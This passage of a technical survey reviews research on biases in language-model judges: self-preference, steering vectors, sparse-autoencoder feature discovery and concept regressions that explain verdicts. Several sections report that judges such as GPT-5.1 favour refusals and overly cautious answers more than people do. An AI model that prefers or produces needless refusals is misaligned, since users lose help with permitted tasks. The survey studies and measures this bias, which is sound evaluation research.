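These explanations make different predictions. If recognition is the cause, the bias should be limited to texts that the judge can identify, and false authorship labels should redirect it. If familiarity is the cause, the bias should disappear among texts that the judge finds equally predictable. If shared standards are the cause, the bias should survive rewording and extend to models with similar training.

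*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made the recognition hypothesis prominent. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 judge news summaries and guess which were their own. GPT-4 guessed correctly 73.5% of the time. Further training raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the differently trained versions that recognised their own summaries better also tended to favour them more. Swapping the authorship labels reversed the preference of both GPT models on one of the two datasets, but made no clear difference on the other or for Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues cautioned that the correlation did not prove that recognition caused the preference.

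Roytburg and colleagues later weakened this evidence by repeating the summary experiment with their control. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick the worse summary when it had written that summary itself than when another model had.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed familiarity instead, noting that judges favour their own text even when nobody tells them who wrote it. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

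perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of n tokens, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain the coding result. The ratio was higher, at 1.88, for code that a judge correctly identified as its own. This is consistent with the recognition hypothesis, but the code a judge identifies most easily may also be the code that best fits its standards.

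Rewriting the answers reduces the bias but doesn't show which cause is responsible, because it removes both familiar wording and clues to authorship. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, rather than write their own text, and then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

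Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. This near-zero average is some evidence that models don't use the same standards to select and to judge, since a model that did might be expected to favour its own choices. However, the models had selected the elements they considered most useful for a story, whereas the judges scored qualities such as originality and coherence.

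In the same study, selections scored about 4.9 when the prompt called them "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it attributed them to "another language model", regardless of who had made them. The label therefore affected the score, but this doesn't show that judges work out the author for themselves when the label is missing.

In medicine, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, by about 8%. It measured self-preference by comparing a judge's ranking of an answer with that of a panel of outside judges. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. This suggests that they favour something related models share, such as style or preferred kinds of evidence, though a judge might also mistake a related model's answer for its own. Wedgwood and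 colleagues link part of GPT-5.1's preference for OpenAI answers to a more specific cause, refusals.

Developers now deliberately train models to have a certain character, meaning a set of dispositions and values. A judge may share its character with the model it supervises, which could give them similar standards. To test this, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Belonging to the same family also didn't help a judge identify the author's character. A judge's character seems to affect its general standards much more than its treatment of similar authors.

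### Steering a judge away from its own answers

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to correct self-preference inside the judge with steering vectors, which researchers have also used against other biases. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied gold labels by majority vote. Barzdukas and colleagues discarded pairs in which position affected the verdict and sorted the rest into three groups:

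- **Illegitimate self-preference:** Llama picks its own summary, but the gold judges prefer GPT-3.5's.
- **Legitimate self-preference:** Llama and the gold judges both prefer Llama's summary.
- **Unbiased agreement:** Llama and the gold judges both prefer GPT-3.5's summary.

Barzdukas and colleagues built steering vectors in two ways. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the judge's average hidden state over biased examples from its average over unbiased ones. The other method starts from examples of illegitimate self-preference and adjusts a vector step by step to make the judge more likely to pick GPT-3.5's summary and less likely to pick its own. They added the vectors at layer 14 while the judge ran. For comparison, they also trained the judge on the gold labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely.

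The first three columns of figures show how many verdicts each method changed. A good method would change all the illegitimate verdicts and none of the others. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the three groups are equally large. The unmodified judge would then match the gold labels 67% of the time.

| Method | Illegitimate changed | Legitimate changed | Agreement changed | Would match gold labels |
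|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 62% |
| CAA, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 61% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 67% |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 21% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 77% |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased verdicts, while a prompt warning the judge about self-preference changed none. But none of the vectors would improve the judge's overall accuracy if the groups were equally large. DPO would improve it, although Barzdukas and colleagues describe training on all the examples, which may inflate DPO's results.

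The side effects suggest that the CAA vectors don't isolate unjustified favouritism. With authorship hidden, the steered judge picks GPT-3.5's summary in 97% of the illegitimate cases, 87% of the legitimate ones and 77% of the agreement cases. It usually picks the other model's summary whether or not that summary is better, so the vectors seem to represent something closer to "choose the other answer" than to "judge fairly".

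The optimised vector's training goal has the same weakness. The right response in every training example was to pick GPT-3.5's summary, so training did not penalise overturning verdicts in which Llama's summary deserved to win. When authorship was hidden, the vector overturned about half of the verdicts that had been correct, which could also happen if it disrupted the judge. The comparisons covered only the warning prompt and DPO, not an arbitrary vector of the same size.

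Barzdukas and colleagues suggest instead that self-preference may involve several directions, or may not correspond to a straight line in the hidden states. That is possible, but a vector that favours the other answer would also produce much the same pattern of results.

Favouritism may not explain most of the verdicts in the illegitimate group. Some could be ordinary mistakes that the judge would also have made about another model's summary. Roytburg and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later warned that corrections aimed at such cases may target the wrong cause. Some of the verdicts may not have been mistakes at all. When people checked the gold labels, they agreed with 84.7% of those in the legitimate group and 90.5% in the agreement group, but only 43.8% in the illegitimate group.

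## Finding unlisted preferences with sparse autoencoders

Wedgwood and colleagues look for preferences that nobody has listed in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find common differences between pairs of answers and a language model to describe each difference. Only then do they check which differences correlate with a judge's verdicts. In the egg example, this method could pick out the friendly wish at the end of the long answer even if no analyst had thought to measure it.

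They used the same three judges as in their position test and the same 27,734 pairs, which come from three datasets of human preferences. Each judge agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with the other judges on about 82%. The gap could come from preferences that judges share and people don't, but noisy human verdicts would also produce it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* to describe what human annotators prefer. Wedgwood and colleagues applied it to LLM judges.

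### From pairs of answers to named features

The SAE's input is the difference between the two answers' embeddings:

d = e(A) − e(B)

where e(A) and e(B) are embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, each a list of 1,536 numbers.

The SAE rewrites d as 32 features, of which only about four are active on an average pair. This limit pushes each feature towards a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of the property, negative if B has more, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that respect. SAEs usually allow only positive values. Movva and colleagues dropped that restriction because it produced redundant features, one for a concept appearing in A and another for the same concept in B.

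The SAE is not given the verdicts, so its features describe how the answers differ, whether or not those differences affect the verdicts. Movva and colleagues call these differences "measurable preferences", because a preference for jokes, for example, can be measured only in a dataset where some pairs of answers differ in jokiness. They call the features that also predict the verdicts "expressed preferences".

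Thirty-two features is a small number, since SAEs that analyse a language model's hidden states often have tens of thousands. Movva and colleagues found that raising the number to 128 made more of the features redundant and didn't improve predictions of human choices. But it also increased the number of distinct features, on one dataset from 24 to 72. A small SAE can therefore miss some unlisted preferences.

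To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs of answers on which the feature is strongly active and writes a short phrase describing how the answers differ, such as "uses emojis". The prompt, which Wedgwood and colleagues reuse, states that the two answers in every pair "differ along a single feature axis", which is an assumption. If a feature mixes warmth with informality, the prompt still pushes the model to describe it as a single concept.

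The next step tests the description on pairs that weren't used to write it. In a separate call, a model gets the phrase and the two answers, but not the feature's value, and judges whether A or B shows the property more strongly. The analyst records +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. Wedgwood and colleagues used 100 pairs for each feature and Movva and colleagues used 300. A feature counts as interpretable if the correlation is statistically significant.

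This test is fairly easy to pass. Even after Movva and colleagues correct for testing 32 features at once, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs, and a description at that threshold accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in its feature. With 100 pairs and the same correction, the correlation would have to reach about 0.31. The number of interpretable features therefore depends partly on the number of pairs tested, and counts from the two studies aren't directly comparable. The average fidelity in Movva and colleagues' study was 0.33, so a typical description gives the gist of a feature but leaves out most of its detail. The researchers recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying answers.

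Some of their other checks are more reassuring. One dataset includes annotators' reasons for their choices, which were not given to the SAE. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the reason matched at least one of the features active on that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features, though a language model did this matching too. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful. This shows that the phrases make sense, but not that they fit the answers. The features were also largely the same when Movva and colleagues retrained the SAE from a different random start or used another company's embedding model.

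### What the method found in human feedback

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants; and Community Alignment, which asks people in several countries to choose between answers that express different values. Like Wedgwood and colleagues, they removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness would dominate the verdicts on them and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

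The table gives the length-adjusted change in an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the property than its rival.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Carries out a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Ends with a stock question such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
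| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit comments | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A fixed list of biases would probably miss the preference for a stock closing question. The results on refusals matter more for evaluating LLM judges. LMArena voters strongly disfavor refusals and often choose sexual or otherwise toxic text over them, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer answers that don't help with violent or illegal requests. A judge that likes refusals could therefore look biased when compared with LMArena voters but normal when compared with HH-RLHF annotators.

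The sustainability result shows that a correct description of a preference can suggest the wrong explanation. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, not environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found answers that raised sustainability where nobody had asked about it. One user who wanted elegant outfits for a formal event was advised to rent or buy second-hand. Three quarters of the annotators also describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, which makes a dislike of environmentalism less likely. The SAE found sustainability because the irrelevant answers in this dataset happened to share that topic.

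Developers can also use a feature to repair data even if they don't fully understand its cause. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the human verdicts, and trained a reward model on the resulting data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Performance on other questions stayed about the same.

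### Measuring the size of a preference

Once the features have names, the analyst estimates how much each one matters to a judge. Wedgwood and colleagues take the pairs on which a feature is active and fit the formula

P(answer 1 wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

Here D is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, and x is the difference in word count, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As before, σ is the logistic function. The length-controlled win-rate difference is then

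Δ = average of [σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)]

over those pairs. It compares the predicted chance of winning with the feature on answer 1's side and with the feature on the other side, while the difference in length stays as it is.

Suppose α = −0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, and take three pairs with length differences of −2, 0 and 2. For the middle pair, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.2) = 55.0% with the feature and σ(−0.2) = 45.0% without it, a difference of 10.0 points. In the other two pairs, the difference shrinks to 7.9 points because length already favours one side. The average is Δ = 8.6 points. The 10-point difference in the middle pair means only that the answer with the property wins 55 times out of 100 instead of 50.

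In their main text, Wedgwood and colleagues describe Δ as the effect of a feature with other features held constant, but the formula in their appendix holds only length constant, so other properties can still confound it.

A judge whose choices depend only on concreteness might pick the more concrete answer 60% of the time. If the more formal answer is also the more concrete one in 80% of pairs, it wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. Formality then gets a Δ of 12 points even though it has no effect on the judge's choices. A regression containing both features would estimate formality's effect as zero. The published differences are therefore best read as associations after an adjustment for length, and they can't be added because two features may reflect the same effect.

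Comparisons between judges and people are somewhat less affected by this problem. Both groups judged the same pairs, so formality is correlated with concreteness to the same degree for each. If Δ for formality is much higher for the judge, the judge weighs something differently, but that could be concreteness rather than formality. Fitting all the features together would help separate them, and this is feasible with the data. When Movva and colleagues combined the ten strongest features from each of five datasets in joint regressions, 47 of the 50 remained significant predictors of human choices.

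### Interpretability against prediction

Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of extracting concepts from embeddings. For each method, they counted the features whose descriptions passed the fidelity test and measured how well all the features together predicted a judge's verdicts. They measured prediction by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the predictor scores a random pair in which the judge chose the first answer higher than a random pair in which it chose the second. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

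| Method | Interpretable features | AUC for GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on embedding differences | 18 of 32 | 0.61 |
| Supervised methods | 0 to 6 | 0.81 |

The supervised methods learn directly from the verdicts. In the version that Wedgwood and colleagues describe in most detail, a small neural network compresses the embeddings of the prompt and an answer into 32 numbers, then scores the answer with a weighted sum of them. Each number is supposed to act as a concept. But training rewards only correct predictions, so it doesn't encourage the network to keep each property in a single number. The network can predict just as well if every number mixes formality, caution and detail, because the final weights can account for the mixture.

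The sparse autoencoder learns features for differences that are common in the answers, including many that don't affect the judge's verdicts. It may learn no feature for a rare property, even if that property alone decides a few verdicts.

The SAE's predictions are much worse than those of the supervised methods, although Wedgwood and colleagues call them competitive. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, the SAE reaches 0.61, and the supervised methods reach 0.81, so the SAE captures only about a third of the signal that embeddings are known to contain. Even that overstates how much the SAE explains, because the 0.61 comes from all 32 features, including the 14 without an adequate description. Someone who knows the 18 named features still can't predict most of GPT-5.1's choices much better than by guessing.

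Some of the gap may arise because the supervised network takes the prompt as input and the SAE doesn't. A joke may suit one question but not another, and a method that uses only the answers has to average over both cases. When Movva and colleagues tested this on human verdicts, adding prompt information to the embeddings raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726, although the gain on HH-RLHF was larger, from 0.647 to 0.674. If LLM judges resemble people in this respect, the missing prompt explains only a small part of the gap.

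SAE features were better at predicting people's verdicts. Across five datasets their average AUC was 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the same verdicts. How close this short list of named properties came to the reward model depended heavily on the dataset. The features captured 93% of the reward model's gain over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

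The SAE did better than two other methods that don't learn from verdicts. Movva and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. On average, only 4.9 of 32 components had descriptions that passed, compared with 19.6 of the SAE's features. When they instead used the embedding's 32 most variable numbers directly, 12.7 had descriptions that passed.

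*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Its reward model has several scoring components, called experts, and a router that weights them based on the prompt. Extra terms in the training loss push the router to rely on few experts at a time and the experts to differ from one another. On a large mixed dataset, this model predicted 83.8% of human choices, about the same as an ordinary reward model, and the descriptions of its experts had an average fidelity of 0.38. On the same data, Movva and colleagues' method predicted 60.4% of choices, with an average fidelity of 0.21.

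The comparison is limited evidence against SAEs. The expert descriptions identify the prompts an expert handles, for example "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", but an investigator of bias needs to know which properties of an answer the expert rewards. The dataset also contains many questions with correct answers, and Movva and colleagues deliberately exclude such questions. And Wang and colleagues build on a strong existing reward model, while the SAE starts from general-purpose embeddings. Wang and colleagues' result does show that training on verdicts can produce readable components, so a method that learns answer properties and verdicts together might do better than either approach in Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison.

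### What the judges preferred

On the combined dataset, the clearest difference between judges and people was that judges more often preferred answers that decline sensitive requests. Other researchers had already reported this, so the result is mainly evidence that the method can recover a known preference without being given it in advance. The human votes are also a doubtful standard here, because if they resemble those on LMArena, moving the judges closer to them would mean rewarding more toxic text.

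The newer findings concern how an answer approaches an unfamiliar situation, and Wedgwood and colleagues report that the judges lean towards answers that are concrete and show empathy. The judges differ from people at least partly in degree. For one of the features involved, Δ was negative for both groups, meaning that the property counted against an answer, but it was at least seven points lower for the judges. Neither concreteness nor empathy is an obvious fault in an answer, so a developer would have to decide whether the judge has a bias or is picking up a quality that hurried annotators undervalue.

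Wedgwood and colleagues also used the features to study self-preference. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. A feature that separates carrying out an inappropriate or harmful request from refusing it was active in about 25% of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not. They conclude that refusals probably explain some of the gap, because GPT-5.1 approves of refusals by OpenAI's models and people do not.

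This kind of explanation is useful because it replaces a vague suspicion of favouritism with a specific preference that a tester can check. It is harder to say how much of the gap it explains. If GPT-5.1 and people agree on 70% of the relevant pairs, as they do overall, a 12-point gap means that GPT-5.1 alone chose the OpenAI answer in 21% of pairs and people alone chose it in 9%. A quarter of 21% is about five points, but the refusal feature may also be active in the opposite disagreements. If it is equally common there, it accounts for about two of those nine points, and its net contribution falls to three of the 12.

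The feature's sign also matters. Its description is about fulfilling harmful requests, and Wedgwood and colleagues report that it was active "for the OpenAI response". But a signed feature can be active in either direction, so that answer may have complied or refused. A preference for refusals explains the judge's choice only if the OpenAI answer refused. If it complied, the judge should have chosen the other answer, and the case is more puzzling. A more direct test would be to remove every pair in which either answer refuses and measure the 12-point gap again.

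### What a feature describes

Because the embeddings come from a separate model, the SAE would produce the same 32 features whichever judge read the pairs. Only the regression changes from judge to judge. This makes it easy to compare GPT-5.1 with Claude or with people on the same features. It also means that a feature called "shows empathy" is no evidence that the judge represents empathy. The judge might respond to second-person phrasing, softer vocabulary, or something else that empathetic answers share. Studying the judge's own processing, or correcting the judge by editing its features, requires an SAE trained on its hidden states, which *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses.

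The data are also observational, since nobody added empathy to an answer to see whether the verdict changed. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that, for human feedback, they can't be sure their features cause people's choices. They add that a model can learn a feature even if it isn't causal, which is a good reason to clean training data but doesn't help explain a judge. For the sustainability answers, the feature's name and large negative effect would have been misleading on their own.

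Language models both write and check the descriptions, so a mistake they share could go unnoticed. For example, the describer might label a feature "formal" when the answers merely lack contractions. If the checker also treats answers without contractions as formal, the description will get a high fidelity score. Having people label a sample of the pairs would expose some of these errors. A better test is to rewrite answers so that only the named property changes, and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

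### The Reddit results and a possible labelling error

Wedgwood and colleagues also applied the method to two specialised collections of Reddit comments, one from a forum for questions about academic life and one from a forum for legal advice. Upvotes supply the human preferences, and GPT-5.1 was the only judge. They report these contrasts:

- On academic questions, Reddit users preferred short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones.
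- On legal questions, users preferred advice to take action oneself, such as filing a lawsuit or installing surveillance equipment, while GPT-5.1 was more cautious. For two features linked to caution, Δ was about 16 points higher for GPT-5.1.
- Users gave high ratings to automated replies that pointed to outside resources, while GPT-5.1 strongly disliked them.

These differences are much larger than those in the main dataset, and there is reason to doubt them. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs, while a judge that picked at random would agree on 50%. Swapped human labels could explain this, because swapping them would turn GPT-5.1's usual 70% agreement into 30%.

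That could easily happen. The Stanford researchers who compiled the Reddit data label a pair 1 when users prefer comment A and 0 when they prefer comment B. Wedgwood and colleagues number their answers 0 and 1, and their label is 1 when answer 1 wins. If they made comment A answer 0 and comment B answer 1, which is the natural order, copying the labels unchanged would reverse every human verdict. Movva and colleagues also used Stanford's data, but they define their label as Stanford does, so they wouldn't have this problem.

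Other results also make the 30% figure look odd. Models that the Stanford researchers trained on such data predict about 72% to 73% of the votes, with a range of 65% to 80% across forums, so the votes follow patterns, although GPT-5.1 could still have the opposite taste. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same generation, agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 80% of comparisons of answers to questions from an engineering forum and a cooking forum. Upvotes differ from volunteers' judgments because they reward jokes and early popularity, but it would be surprising if that difference lowered agreement to 30%.

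Movva and colleagues' own Reddit results are mixed. Users favour comments without exact data or external links by seven points, which fits poorly with a preference for automated replies full of links. They also favour informal language by seven points, which matches what Wedgwood and colleagues report. The sample covers many forums, so it may not show what happens in two particular ones. Agreement below chance can also be real, as it was for the reward model that scored 8.9% on safety questions.

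A labelling error is still the more likely explanation. It wouldn't affect GPT-5.1's measured preferences, which come from its own verdicts, so GPT-5.1 would still favour long, formal academic comments and cautious legal advice. But it would reverse the sign of the measured human preferences. If the true Δ for a cautious answer were +8 points for both GPT-5.1 and Reddit users, reversed labels would record −8 for the users and create a false gap of 16 points. Correcting the labels would also remove the strange result about automated replies, because users and GPT-5.1 would then both disfavour them.

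This is easy to check because Stanford's data include the vote score of both comments in every pair, and the preferred comment should always have the higher score. Until someone compares those scores with the labels in Wedgwood and colleagues' analysis, developers shouldn't use the Reddit contrasts as evidence that GPT-5.1 departs from human preferences.

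## Concepts named by a language model and weighed by regression

A language model can propose concepts itself, rather than name features that a sparse autoencoder has already found. It reads pairs of answers along with the verdicts, names concepts that might separate the winners from the losers, and scores every pair on those concepts. A regression then estimates how much each concept counts towards the verdict. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) used this method to explain human choices, two reward models and nine LLM judges built from five models with different prompts.

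### Naming and scoring the concepts

The data cover eight domains with 800 pairs of answers each. Five come from Reddit: general questions, travel, food, legal advice, and book and film recommendations. The other three are programming questions from Stack Overflow; PKU, a set of safety comparisons; and UltraFeedback, a general collection labeled by GPT-4. Calderon and colleagues used half of each domain to discover concepts and the other half to fit and test the regression.

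Gemini 1.5 Pro read five pairs at a time and proposed ten concepts that could explain the preferences. In early trials it repeatedly proposed general concepts such as helpfulness, so the prompts for half of the batches ruled out ten common ones. Removing duplicates left 624 concepts. Of these, 75 had come up in at least half of the domains, and the rest were more specialised, such as "Recipe Modification".

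Gemini then turned each pair of answers into a list of numbers, one per concept. In one version, it compared the two answers and gave +1 if the first fit the concept better, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal or the concept was irrelevant. In the other, it graded each answer separately from 1 to 7, and the concept's value was the difference between the two grades.

Six people also labelled 400 of these comparisons each. Their average agreement with one another was 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini's agreement with their majority was 0.33, so it was roughly as good as a person at this task. However, people often disagree about which of two answers shows more "authority".

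### The regression

A concept can matter in one domain and be irrelevant in another, so each concept j has a shared weight bⱼ and a domain-specific adjustment sⱼ:

P(first answer wins) = σ(Σⱼ (bⱼ + sⱼ) xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the pair's value on concept j. For a pair from an unfamiliar domain, the model drops the adjustments and uses the shared weights alone. Training minimises

Σ over pairs [loss(b + s) + α × loss(b)] + λ₁ Σ|b| + λ₂ Σ|s|

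where the loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. The α term makes the shared weights predict well without the adjustments. The last two terms penalise every non-zero weight, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves a list short enough to read.

The equation has no term for position. Calderon and colleagues enter every pair in both orders. When explaining a judge, they discard the roughly 10% to 30% of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order, so the explanations cover only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders.

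### Explaining a single verdict

Suppose a judge prefers the long egg answer to the short one. The grades and weights below are invented, but the weights are realistic in size.

| Concept | Long answer | Short answer | Difference | Weight (shared + food) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 6 | 4 | +2 | 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 | +0.24 |
| Usefulness | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 | +0.13 |
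| Tone | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Focus | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | −0.18 |

The contributions add up to 0.24, so the long answer's predicted chance of winning is σ(0.24) = 56%. According to this explanation, the long answer won mainly because it was more informative, despite being less focused.

Calderon and colleagues report a different quantity, the lift, which is the percentage by which the predicted chance would rise if the answer gained one more point on a concept. In the example, the lift is 5.7% for usefulness and 5.2% for informativeness. Lift depends on the weight but not on how the two answers differ, so it ranks the concepts in the same order for every pair in a domain. It is therefore a reasonable summary of a judge's overall tendencies, and its average is about 50 × (bⱼ + sⱼ)%. The contributions are more informative about a single verdict.

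An explanation can also do without weights. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) study judges that label requests harmful or harmless in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. They explain that it chose "harmful" because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". A separate model proposes these concepts. A tool called LIME estimates which words affected the decision, and another model call discards any concept that those words don't support. A developer can see from the "despite" half which exception to add to the judge's criteria. Gajcin and colleagues also merge many such explanations into general rules. Depending on the dataset, these rules reproduced 71% to 98% of the decisions of one judge, Granite Guardian.

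### Accuracy and usefulness

On pairs held out from training, Calderon and colleagues' regression predicted 78% to 85% of the LLM judges' verdicts and about 70% of the reward models'. It predicted about 66% of human choices, as many as the best LLM judge they tested. When they left a domain out of training and used only the shared weights to predict it, average accuracy fell by just over one percentage point.

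Calderon and colleagues' data also make it more likely that, as suspected, reversed labels explain Wedgwood and colleagues' Reddit result, in which GPT-5.1 apparently agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs. Both studies drew on the same Stanford collection, but Calderon and colleagues' LLM judges agreed with users on 61% to 68% of the legal questions. The samples differ, though, because Calderon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length with a clear gap in votes.

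Calderon and colleagues tested whether the named concepts matter to a judge by trying to exploit them, since accurate prediction doesn't prove that they do. They took the four concepts with the largest weights in each domain, told another model to consider them while answering 400 new questions, and had the judge compare these answers with the same model's ordinary ones. As a control, they repeated this with four random concepts. Ties count as half a win.

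| Judge | Model writing the answers | Win rate, top concepts | Win rate, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM (reward model) | GPT-4o mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| QRM (reward model) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

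The top concepts beat the random ones every time, by 10 to 21 points. But the top concepts are mostly broad virtues such as expertise and helpfulness, while the random ones can include narrow concepts such as recipe modification. Any judge might prefer answers from a model told to show expertise. A stricter control would use a different judge's top concepts, to test whether the explanation captures preferences specific to this judge.

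The second test used the pairs on which a judge's verdict changed when their order was reversed. Calderon and colleagues asked the judge to decide these pairs again using the four concepts that mattered more to people than to the judge. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreement with people on these pairs rose by 5.2 points, compared with 1.8 for random concepts. These pairs made up 21% of the total, so the gain over the whole dataset was about one point.

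### Using the judge's own reasons as data

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) get the concepts from the judge they want to explain. The judge compares two essays, names a winner, and then lists the qualities on which the winner is better. GPT-5.4 groups the judge's phrases into shared features, so each pair of essays has a winner and a set of cited features.

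The statistical model gives every essay an unknown score on every feature and assumes that the scores drive both the verdict and the citations:

P(first essay wins) = σ(Σₖ Δₖ + β)

P(judge cites feature k) = σ(mₖ + γₖ)

Here Δₖ is the first essay's score on feature k minus the second's, and mₖ is the winner's lead on that feature. The constant β measures position bias, and γₖ measures how readily the judge mentions feature k in general. If the first essay leads by 1.2 on vocabulary and trails by 0.5 on grammar, and β is 0.3, the first essay's chance of winning is σ(1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3) = σ(1.0) ≈ 73%.

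After fitting the model, Arnaudo and colleagues keep only the features for which real differences between essays, rather than estimation error, account for more than half of the spread in scores. They then refit the model with those features.

The study applied this method to four judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Each judge compared 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 essays by English learners, and another 2,000 from 100 persuasive essays by school students. Between 6 and 16 features remained for each judge. The essays' total scores correlated with human grades at 0.89 to 0.92 for the learners' essays and 0.77 to 0.86 for the persuasive essays. Position bias varied widely, and β reached 2.6 in absolute value for one judge. At that value, a judge comparing two equally good essays would pick the one in its favoured position 93% of the time.

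Arnaudo and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the spread of the essays' scores on it. For the persuasive essays, the four judges gave control of the thesis almost equal importance, between 0.94 and 1.01, but the importance of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. These differences are hard to interpret, because a judge with more consistent verdicts gets larger scores on every feature. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest spread on 9 of the 15 features that most of the judges shared, which may only mean that its verdicts were less consistent.

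The division of the total among the features is less certain than the total. The verdict depends only on the sum of the Δs, so moving half a point from an essay's grammar score to its vocabulary score leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Almost all the evidence for the division therefore comes from the citations, which the model predicts poorly. Its squared error on citations was 3% to 23% lower than that of a forecast based only on how often the judge mentions each feature. On verdicts, its squared error was 72% to 85% lower than that of a similar baseline.

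The judge also writes the reasons itself, after giving its verdict. If the judge responds to one property but cites another, the model will attribute the verdict to the cited property.

### Correlated concepts

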